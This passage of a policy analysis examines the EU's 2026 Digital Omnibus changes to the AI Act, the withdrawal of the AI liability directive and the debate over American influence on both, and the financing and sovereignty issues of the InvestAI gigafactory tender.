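| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
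| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |

The delay will have effects beyond the dates in the table. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every later unit of the same type and model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers without meeting the high-risk rules. Few companies leave software unchanged for long, so the exemption will matter more for AI built into equipment. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

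Several duties also became lighter. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough about it. Some of the concessions for small firms, including simpler technical documentation and lower maximum fines, now extend to somewhat larger ones. Under strict conditions, more companies may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. Machinery moves out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can lift AI Act requirements where sector laws already give at least the same protection.

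The new bans are the clearest tightening of the rules. They cover systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Even where the provider never intended that use, they cover general systems that can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The law firm Paul, Weiss links the bans to the investigations into sexualised images made with Grok.

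The AI Office also now has sole charge, with some exceptions, of AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can carry out inspections, accept binding commitments and impose penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for continuing breaches, new powers that National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares to those of competition authorities. The Omnibus left unchanged the earlier bans, the list of high-risk uses and most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.

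The Commission had proposed that the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether technical standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. In the final law, Parliament and the Council dropped this condition and made the latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies got certainty and the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but the rules will now apply even if the standards are late again.

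Parliament and the Council were stricter than the Commission on most other points. The Commission had proposed replacing companies' duty to train staff with encouragement from governments. It had also proposed that developers no longer have to register systems that are on the high-risk list but that they have themselves judged not to be high-risk. Registration lets outsiders see who has claimed this exception. Parliament and the Council kept both duties in lighter form, cut the extra time for marking AI content by two months, and added the bans. They also added the move of machinery, which was more lenient than the Commission's proposal.

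### Simplification or deregulation

Parliament and the Council present the amendments as a way to make the Act workable. In the law's preamble, they say that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities have made the burden "heavier than expected", and that the changes help companies "without reducing the level of protection". Lawyers who advise companies mostly agree that the amendments removed little of substance. Paul, Weiss tells clients to expect a modest delay, "not a relaxation of the road to full AI Act implementation".

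In November 2025, as drafts of the package leaked, 127 civil society groups and trade unions called it "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". They were criticizing the whole package, including the privacy changes, and their description is too strong for the AI law that passed. But the preamble's claim about protection is also too strong, because a job applicant whom software rejects in 2027 will not have the protection that the original Act promised for August 2026.

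The lack of standards was a good reason for the delay. Standards give developers an agreed way to show that they comply, and without them a small company has to guess what, for example, adequate data quality means. This justification is less comfortable because the Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, which were due by February 2026 and still a draft in July. The softer training duty and the exemptions for larger firms have little to do with late standards, and "deregulation" is a fair word for these changes, though the rules involved are fairly minor.

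The argument over the liability proposal was different, because withdrawing it removed no existing duty. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE had written in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024) that "the easiest burden to remove is one yet to be put in place." Voss replied that companies would now face 27 different national systems, and Nannini argues that this hurts European start-ups most, since large American firms can afford the lawyers.

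That part of Voss's case is doubtful. The directive would have set only a minimum, so countries could have kept rules more favourable to claimants, and it left the definition of fault largely to them. Companies would still have needed lawyers in each country. Verfassungsblog concludes that the withdrawal affects victims more than businesses, which seems right.

### Did American pressure cause either step?

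The timing of the withdrawal looks bad. *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* (Datta and Hartmann, 2025) reported that the Commission added the directive to the list of withdrawals in the final version of its work programme, which implies that an earlier version had left it out. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, was still publicly defending the directive that same day, according to Nannini. ITI, a lobby group for American technology companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, had urged the EU to consider withdrawing it.

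The late timing of the decision does not show that American pressure caused it, however. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see EU’s AI liability law dropped* that Virkkunen had pushed strongly for the withdrawal and that McGrath was not fully committed to resisting it. Virkkunen denied acting under American pressure and said the aim was competitiveness, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*. She would have said so in either case, so her denial is weak evidence. The record of the previous year is much stronger evidence. Most governments had doubts by May 2024, France wanted the talks to stop, and several groups in Parliament were hostile two weeks before Vance gave his speech, which did not mention liability. Mügge and Saari (2025), in *The EU AI Policy Pivot*, read the withdrawal as a failure to gather enough support, "a sign of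 dissensus, not consensus". Washington may have affected when the withdrawal was announced, but the directive would probably have failed without American pressure.

The argument that the US influenced the Omnibus rests on the Commission's reversal over delaying the AI Act. In July 2025 the Commission was still refusing a delay, but by November, after a summer of tariff threats, it was proposing one. The Financial Times reported that month that Brussels had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration.

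But Europeans were asking for the same thing, and more openly. Mügge and Saari recount that technology executives were already discussing a "drastically simplified" AI framework with European leaders during the Paris summit. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, whose 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda, called for a pause in the high-risk rules that September. The standards were also late, and the August 2026 deadline would have forced a decision whoever was US president.

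The law's content is the best evidence against the idea that American pressure caused it. Washington's one specific request about the AI Act was about the code of practice for general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not delay the duties behind that code. It gave the AI Office more power over AI on the largest platforms, most of which are American, and added a ban that could apply to xAI. American sellers of hiring software gain from the delay, but so do their European competitors. The proposal did not satisfy Washington either, since Howard Lutnick made his steel offer in Brussels five days later.

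## The €200 billion InvestAI pledge and the gigafactories

Von der Leyen's InvestAI plan aimed to mobilise €200 billion of AI investment in Europe. According to Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025), the EU would contribute only €50 billion, and companies and investors had announced the other €150 billion the day before she announced the plan. The most specific part of the plan was €20 billion for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models. By early December 2026 the EU had opened a tender for them and postponed its deadlines more than once, but had not chosen any builders.

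### What the €200 billion contained

When the Commission promises to mobilise money, it counts both public funds and the private investment it hopes they will attract. The €200 billion was therefore a forecast of total spending, most of which would not pass through the EU's accounts.

The €150 billion pledge came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral, led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The same group organised the July 2025 letter asking for a pause in the AI Act. International investors, not the companies themselves, had "earmarked" the money for AI-related opportunities in Europe over five years. The commitment is weak because investors who find nothing attractive can keep their money, and those who do invest might well have done so anyway. Even a complete tally of AI investment in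 Europe up to 2030 would therefore not show how much of it the pledge had caused.

The EU's €50 billion is not much clearer. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) states a purpose for only one new sum, the €20 billion gigafactory fund, and does not break down the other €30 billion. It also mentions €10 billion for AI factories, smaller centres attached to Europe's public supercomputers, but as existing support.

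The Commission said its initial contribution would come from existing programmes: Digital Europe, the research programme Horizon Europe, and InvestEU, which supports private investment. Governments could add money from their cohesion funds, which the EU provides mainly for its poorer regions. The EU budget did not grow, so whatever the gigafactories received would no longer be available for the programmes' other projects.

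Even the €20 billion was only partly public money. The Commission described a layered fund in which EU money would take on some of the risk to attract private partners. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* therefore calls it a public-private scheme.

### From 76 proposals to a tender

In Paris the Commission planned four gigafactories, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips, about four times as many as the AI factories then under construction. In spring 2025 it invited companies to express interest in building one. It received 76 expressions of interest (BeBeez, *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative*, 2025). The respondents included data centre operators, telecoms companies, power suppliers and investors, and the Commission said the number went "well beyond" its expectations (PYMNTS, *European Commission Reports ‘Very High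 Momentum and Interest’ in AI Infrastructure*). Virkkunen said the vast majority of the responses were European, and by then spoke of four to five sites (Euronews, *Most interest in AI gigafactory builds is European, Commission says*, 2025).

The 76 expressions of interest were non-binding. They showed that many firms wanted to hear the terms, but not that anyone would pay to use the finished sites. In a policy brief that October, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung argued that the Commission was treating a shortage of computing power as the main reason for Europe's weakness in AI, when the success of the gigafactories would depend on demand.

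On 4 December 2025 the Commission signed a memorandum with the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's public lender, and its investment fund. The bank agreed to advise the consortia that had responded, so that they could turn their ideas into projects that lenders would consider, according to Commersant's *European Commission and the European Investment Bank Group will support the development*. The bank did not promise to finance any site. Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reports that the official tender had by then slipped to early 2026.

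The EU wanted to run the scheme through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), in which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, but EuroHPC's mandate did not cover gigafactories. The Council extended the mandate to cover them on 16 January 2026 with Regulation 2026/150 (Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026)). The regulation allows public bodies to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment at the start, or to commit to buying computing time once the site is running. In its answers to prospective bidders, EuroHPC JU said that each consortium could choose between these two kinds of support, and that the tender would open in February 2026 or later.

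The call opened on 30 July for up to seven sites and offered only the second kind of support. Eighteen member states had signed up to buy computing time jointly, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland but not the Netherlands, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

### How the financing works

Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a consortium finances, builds and runs the gigafactory. The EU and at least one state pay for a guaranteed share of its computing time for five years from the site's opening, which must happen within 18 months of signing. The EU's payments cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, which includes chips, storage, networks and similar equipment but not the building or running costs. States must at least match the EU's payments.

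There are two lots, and money for each site comes in two phases:

| | Lot 1: medium sites | Lot 2: large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| Maximum EU payment per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Maximum EU payment per site, phase 2 | €400 million | €800 million |

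EuroHPC measures these sizes in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. It wants bidders to install the newest hardware. A newer chip counts as more than one H100, so a large site can qualify with far fewer than 100,000 chips. xAI was already running 100,000 H100s at one site in Memphis in 2024.

Suppose a consortium wins a contract for a large site and spends €1.5 billion on computing equipment in the first phase. Seventeen per cent of that is €255 million, but the EU's contribution is capped at €200 million. If the host country pays the same, the consortium receives €400 million, or €80 million a year for five years. This covers 27% of the equipment cost. Other customers have to cover the rest, as well as the building, electricity and staff. The consortium also has to raise the full €1.5 billion before the first public payment arrives.

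If the site then spends another €2.5 billion on equipment in the second phase, the EU's maximum contribution for that phase would be 17% of that sum, or €425 million, well below the €800 million ceiling. The site would receive a total of €625 million from the EU for €4 billion of equipment, compared with the advertised maximum of €1 billion.

The example matters for the headline figures because EuroHPC estimates the total investment at €4–5 billion or more per gigafactory. The EU will contribute at most €5 billion across all seven sites. If it covers 17% of the cost of computing equipment, the sites would have to buy about €29 billion of equipment to receive the full amount. That is almost all of the €30 billion that the Commission expects the programme to mobilise, leaving little for buildings. Unless the sites turn out larger or more expensive than expected, the EU will probably spend less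 than €5 billion.

The Commission's €30 billion figure combines €10 billion of public money, half from the EU and half from the member states, with €20 billion of private investment. Adding them is slightly odd because, under a purchase model, the public money comes later, as revenue. If the seven sites cost €30 billion to build, investors and banks must find the full amount first, and public payments return part of it over the following years. The guaranteed income should make borrowing easier, which is the purpose of the scheme. The scheme also protects taxpayers, who owe nothing if a site never opens.

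Sedlák writes in *Sliby vs. realita*, a report published on a Czech technology website, that the Commission originally wanted to invest €20 billion and ended up with €10 billion. This may be too harsh, because the original fund was also meant to include private money and the announcement did not specify the public and private shares. Total planned investment has grown from €20 billion for four sites to €30 billion for seven, which is somewhat less per site.

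### The €1 billion and the €4 billion

Only the first phase has firm EU funding. It provides €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones, a total of €1 billion from the EU's current long-term budget, for 2021–2027. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, on the EU creating a successor to EuroHPC, and on the consortia meeting their targets. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) pointed out that the member states had yet to agree on the 2028–2034 budget when the tender opened.

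If the €4 billion did not arrive and the consortia built only what the first phase requires, the seven sites would together have the equivalent of 220,000 H100s instead of 600,000. EuroHPC puts Europe's most powerful AI factory, the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, at about 24,000 H100 equivalents. Four of the seven gigafactories would then be roughly the size of JUPITER. Bidders must still submit a binding plan for the full expansion, although the EU has not committed to funding it.

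Press coverage of the funding and chip requirements was uneven. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, made clear that most of the money was not guaranteed, but said every site would have at least 100,000 chips, a minimum that applies only to large sites at full size.

### Why the deadlines moved

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. In October the Commission moved it to 3 December, after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, saying that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). At the end of November the deadline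 for large sites moved to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)).

The Spanish report and the EuroHPC notice do not contradict each other, because they concern different decisions. The report may well be accurate, but it appeared on 22 October, three weeks before the deadline, and a consortium preparing a bid worth billions has little reason to submit it early. The absence of bids at that stage is therefore almost no evidence about the level of interest. The EuroHPC notice gives no reason for the first extension.

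The budget explanation is credible for the medium sites because the Council of the EU had foreseen the problem. In a note on the draft regulation, it was concerned that governments would have too little time to raise their contributions, especially from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. EuroHPC told bidders that states had to commit money before the tender opened, though those without an approved 2026 budget could do so provisionally and confirm six weeks before bids were due. Under the original timetable, they had to confirm by 1 October. Government delays would also explain missing bids, because a consortium can hardly finish its financial plan without knowing what its host country will pay.

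They do not explain everything, though. The latest extension for large sites suggests that some consortia were not ready either, even though their partners were known. One is a Spanish consortium of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. The evidence so far points to slow preparation by governments and companies. It will not be clear whether the terms are also unattractive until the deadlines pass.

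The delays annoyed at least one bidder that had its plans in place. České Radiokomunikace (CRA) wants to expand the large data centre it is building near Prague into a gigafactory. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the project, told Sedlák that yet another unexpected postponement did not look very professional, and that Europe needed to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork.

The Commission still expects to choose the winning consortia in early 2027. A consortium that signed that spring could open its site as late as autumn 2028, more than three and a half years after the Paris summit, and could initially build it only to the smaller size.

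### American chips and American customers

The Commission's main argument for gigafactories is independence. Virkkunen called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", and European leaders fear that foreign governments could use technology as a weapon against them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC therefore requires that a company under European control lead each project, that operating data stay in the EU, and that staff of the lead company or the host do the critical technical work on EU territory. Bidders should also have European-controlled software running within four years of the site's opening.

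EuroHPC only encourages the use of European chip designs, and only by the second phase. The Commission signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so that consortia would have "seamless access to necessary hardware". It presented the letters as a follow-up to the EU-US trade deal. No European company sells comparable chips in these quantities, so there is no real alternative for now. But the letters do little to reduce the political risk, because the US government controls chip exports and the letters do not bind it. If relations with Washington worsen, the chips a site has already installed will keep working, and the difficulty will come only when it needs to expand or replace them.

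The rules on customers are more contentious. Consortia may sign up hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as anchor customers that take a big block of capacity and resell it. The sovereignty conditions might not apply to the services these companies sell from the site, although the site's operator must still screen all end users. EuroHPC's reason is that large customers can help a gigafactory open on time and cover its costs in the early years.

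Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers big enough to make a site viable will probably include the firms whose dominance the policy is meant to reduce. The Commission's impact assessment for a planned law on cloud computing and AI supports this concern, finding that European data centres often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because these contracts bring a faster return. Open Future, which campaigns for public digital infrastructure, also questions whether Europe's AI companies and researchers will need computing centres of this size.

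The objection is strong but applies to only part of each site. The EU and the states buy their computing time from the consortium under the sovereignty rules, so a university using that share gets the promised protection. A hospital that rents Microsoft's services in the same building may not get it, though it would be no worse off than in one of Microsoft's own data centres. The Commission should be more concerned that its guaranteed purchases reduce the risk of the whole site, including the part that Microsoft would use.

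EuroHPC responds that dependence on a few big customers should be temporary, and it asks bidders for a timetable for attracting more European ones. Meeting such a timetable depends largely on whether those customers exist. CRA has signed agreements with two, Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want tens of megawatts of capacity, while even a medium gigafactory is supposed to have at least 120 megawatts at full size.
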